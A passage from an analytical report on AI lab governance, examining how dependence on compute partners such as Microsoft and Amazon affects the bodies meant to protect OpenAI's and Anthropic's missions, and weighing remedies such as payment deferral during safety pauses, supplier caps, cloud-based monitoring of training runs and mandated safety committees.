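Partners now depend on the labs too. Microsoft's share price fell when news broke of Altman's dismissal, according to the Harvard Law Review chapter. A partner with so much to lose is less likely to cut off a lab's access to chips. But it has more reason to care who runs the lab, so it may intervene sooner when the chief executive and the body meant to protect the lab's mission fall out.

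Amazon has somewhat less reason to oppose a delay at Anthropic because it also owns part of OpenAI, a rival lab. In the earlier example, a six-month delay lowers Anthropic's value by $84 billion. If all of that value went to OpenAI, Amazon would lose about $12.2 billion on its 14.5% of Anthropic but gain about $4.2 billion on its 5% of OpenAI, offsetting about a third of the loss. The OpenAI stake would also make it easier for Amazon to do without Anthropic in a dispute.

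Cloud companies' fear of scandal gives them a strong interest in preventing failures that their customers notice. It gives them a weaker incentive to prevent rare disasters, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

### Could a mission body be too strong?

Fried and Reiter argue that a mission body that avoids conflict has not necessarily failed. They agree that such a body may do too little, but warn that it may also do too much, because its members answer to nobody and gain nothing when the company does well.

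The main example is a dispute at Ben & Jerry's that followed the two decades of private settlements. In July 2021 its independent directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts, divestment by several American states and lawsuits followed. Unilever responded in 2022 by bypassing the directors and giving the Israeli company permanent rights, so the sales that the directors had tried to end continued.

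Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors nearly destroyed the company by dismissing Altman. Several of its more safety-minded researchers later left to start competing firms, so the dismissal may have made OpenAI less safe.

They therefore approve of the power Anthropic's stockholders had, before the public offering, to end the trust by a large enough majority. They expect it to deter the trustees from going too far. They and the people who think dependence weakens governance both believe that a mission body will behave more cautiously if others can punish it, but they disagree about whether that is good.

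The answer depends on who judges risk better. Fear of removal may improve trustees' decisions if they tend to act rashly, but it could be disastrous if a lab is about to release something very dangerous. Two examples cannot settle this, and neither involved a mission body blocking a particular AI model.

The Ben & Jerry's case shows the limits of a veto. The company's directors could refuse to renew a licence, but Unilever could still keep the ice cream on sale. Similarly, if the OpenAI Foundation halted a release, Microsoft's licence might still allow it to use the model.

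### Are rivals and founders the larger danger?

A lab with no outside partners would still lose customers if it paused alone. Both labs cited their competitors when they loosened their safety rules, and neither mentioned its investors. In September 2026 Altman talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, but Siddiqui notes that the labs may find it hard to agree. If competition is the main problem, making OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft would do little to solve it.

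Competition and dependence are hard to separate, because when one lab raises money from its partners, its rivals are under pressure to raise more too. Amodei's memo on Gulf investors is an example.

Founders and chief executives also have more direct power than any partner, since release decisions normally start with them. In 2023 the OpenAI directors' main opponent was Altman, and Microsoft's job offers greatly strengthened his position. Partners may therefore matter most as allies of a chief executive in a dispute with the body meant to protect the lab's mission. This influence would be hard to see in a contract, because the partner would not need to demand anything for itself.

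Some bodies meant to protect a lab's mission have conflicting interests even without pressure from partners. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, holds a stake in OpenAI worth about $167 billion. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by 8.7%, the figure used in the earlier Anthropic example, the foundation would have about $14.5 billion less to spend on its charitable work.

By May 2026 the Foundation had also placed all but one of its directors on the commercial company's board. Aprill said of this overlap that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Harvard Law Review chapter reviews research on other foundation-owned companies, which suggests that some distance between a foundation's directors and the company's managers helps prevent this. Kolter and Christiano have some of that distance because neither votes on the commercial board.

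### Could cloud companies act as a check on labs?

A government could use the same dependence to enforce safety rules. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four jobs for companies that sell computing power: protecting AI systems from theft, keeping records of how customers use computing power, verifying what those customers are doing, and acting against customers who break the rules. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests borrowing the "know your customer" checks that banks use.

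A cloud company could detect a large training run without reading the customer's data. It could estimate the number of operations by multiplying the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the time it takes. For example, 50,000 chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about 16 times the level at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The cloud company could report the run to a regulator, which could ask the lab for its safety tests.

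Cloud companies can cut off access quickly, as AWS did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. But the companies best placed to watch the labs also have strong conflicts of interest. Amazon earns money from Anthropic's training runs and from its stake in the company, so it might be slow to report a problem. SpaceX competes with Anthropic through xAI, so it might be too quick to report one, or might use the threat of reporting to raise its price.

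A workable scheme would leave the judgement to a regulator and have the cloud company supply records and carry out the regulator's orders. Confidentiality would still be hard to protect, because usage records would reveal a lab's plans to a supplier that may be a rival. A lab that spreads its work across several suppliers is safer from pressure by any one of them, but each supplier then sees less of what the lab is doing.

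In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. The proposal would not have covered American labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Its reporting requirement relied on an executive order that President Trump revoked a year later. The EU AI Act puts its duties on the company that provides a model, not on the owner of the data centre.

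### What might protect a mission body?

| Remedy | The problem it addresses | Does it exist in a known contract or law? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right to defer payments during a safety pause | Bills that fall due during a pause | Not among the reported terms of Anthropic's contracts; OpenAI's are mostly unpublished |
| Published investor rights | Pressure that outsiders cannot see | Partly: Anthropic published its agreement, OpenAI has not |
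| Cap on one supplier's share | A threat from a single partner | None known; Amazon's and Google's caps limit their shareholdings, not their sales |
| Public computing capacity | The lack of another supplier | Only on a far smaller scale, mainly for researchers |
| Pay and loans tied to safety | Staff and investors who profit from risk | Proposals |
| Safety committee required by law | A board without a clear power to say no | OpenAI has one by agreement with California; no general law known |

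A right to defer payments would help a lab that is short of cash. Anthropic's commitments average $5.9 billion a month, so postponing six months of payments by half a year each would keep about $35 billion in the bank. At Broadcom's 9% interest rate, the deferral would cost about $1.6 billion. In the earlier example, the lab that started with $15 billion would finish a six-month delay with about $29 billion instead of running out, but it would still owe the deferred payments soon afterwards. Anthropic has enough cash to manage without such a right.

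Suppliers would worry that a lab might declare a safety pause to delay paying its bills, much as OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI under its old contract with Microsoft. Charging interest on the delayed payments would reduce this incentive, and an outside body could certify the pause. Suppliers with large loans might still refuse to allow delays.

Publishing investors' rights would be cheaper and would show who can veto what. It would not reveal informal pressure, such as a phone call from a worried investor, and a company could still redact sensitive terms, as Anthropic did in its supply contracts.

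A cap on one supplier's share of a lab's compute commitments would affect OpenAI and Anthropic very differently. If the cap were a third, OpenAI's contracts with Oracle and Microsoft would both exceed it, at about 41% and 34% of its known total. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google is about 13% of its total. Adding Broadcom's lease, which is also for Google-designed chips, would raise that to about 27%, so a regulator would have to decide whether to group commitments by seller or by technology. During a shortage, a strict cap might simply leave a lab with less computing power.

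The Harvard Law Review chapter suggests changing what staff and investors gain from taking risks. A lab could give employees more shares if it avoids accidents and fewer if it does not. It could also issue debt that is cancelled if it meets social goals, or cheap debt that turns into shares if its founders abandon the mission, which would reduce everyone else's ownership. But safety is hard to measure, and some dangers may appear long after employees have received their shares. Few lenders may want to buy such debt in the amounts a frontier lab needs.

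The law professors Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require a board-level safety committee at AI start-ups. This would extend something like OpenAI's arrangement to labs that have not chosen it. The committee's members would still have to consider how staff and suppliers might react to a halt. A legal duty could make a halt easier to defend to them, because the members could say they had no choice.

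Public computing capacity would give a lab an alternative if a partner withdrew, but matching the five gigawatts that Amazon has offered Anthropic would cost about $220 billion, at Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt. Some of that capacity would have to stay unused so that it was available in an emergency. A government that provided the capacity would also become a compute partner, with its own views about which models the lab should release and who should be able to use them.
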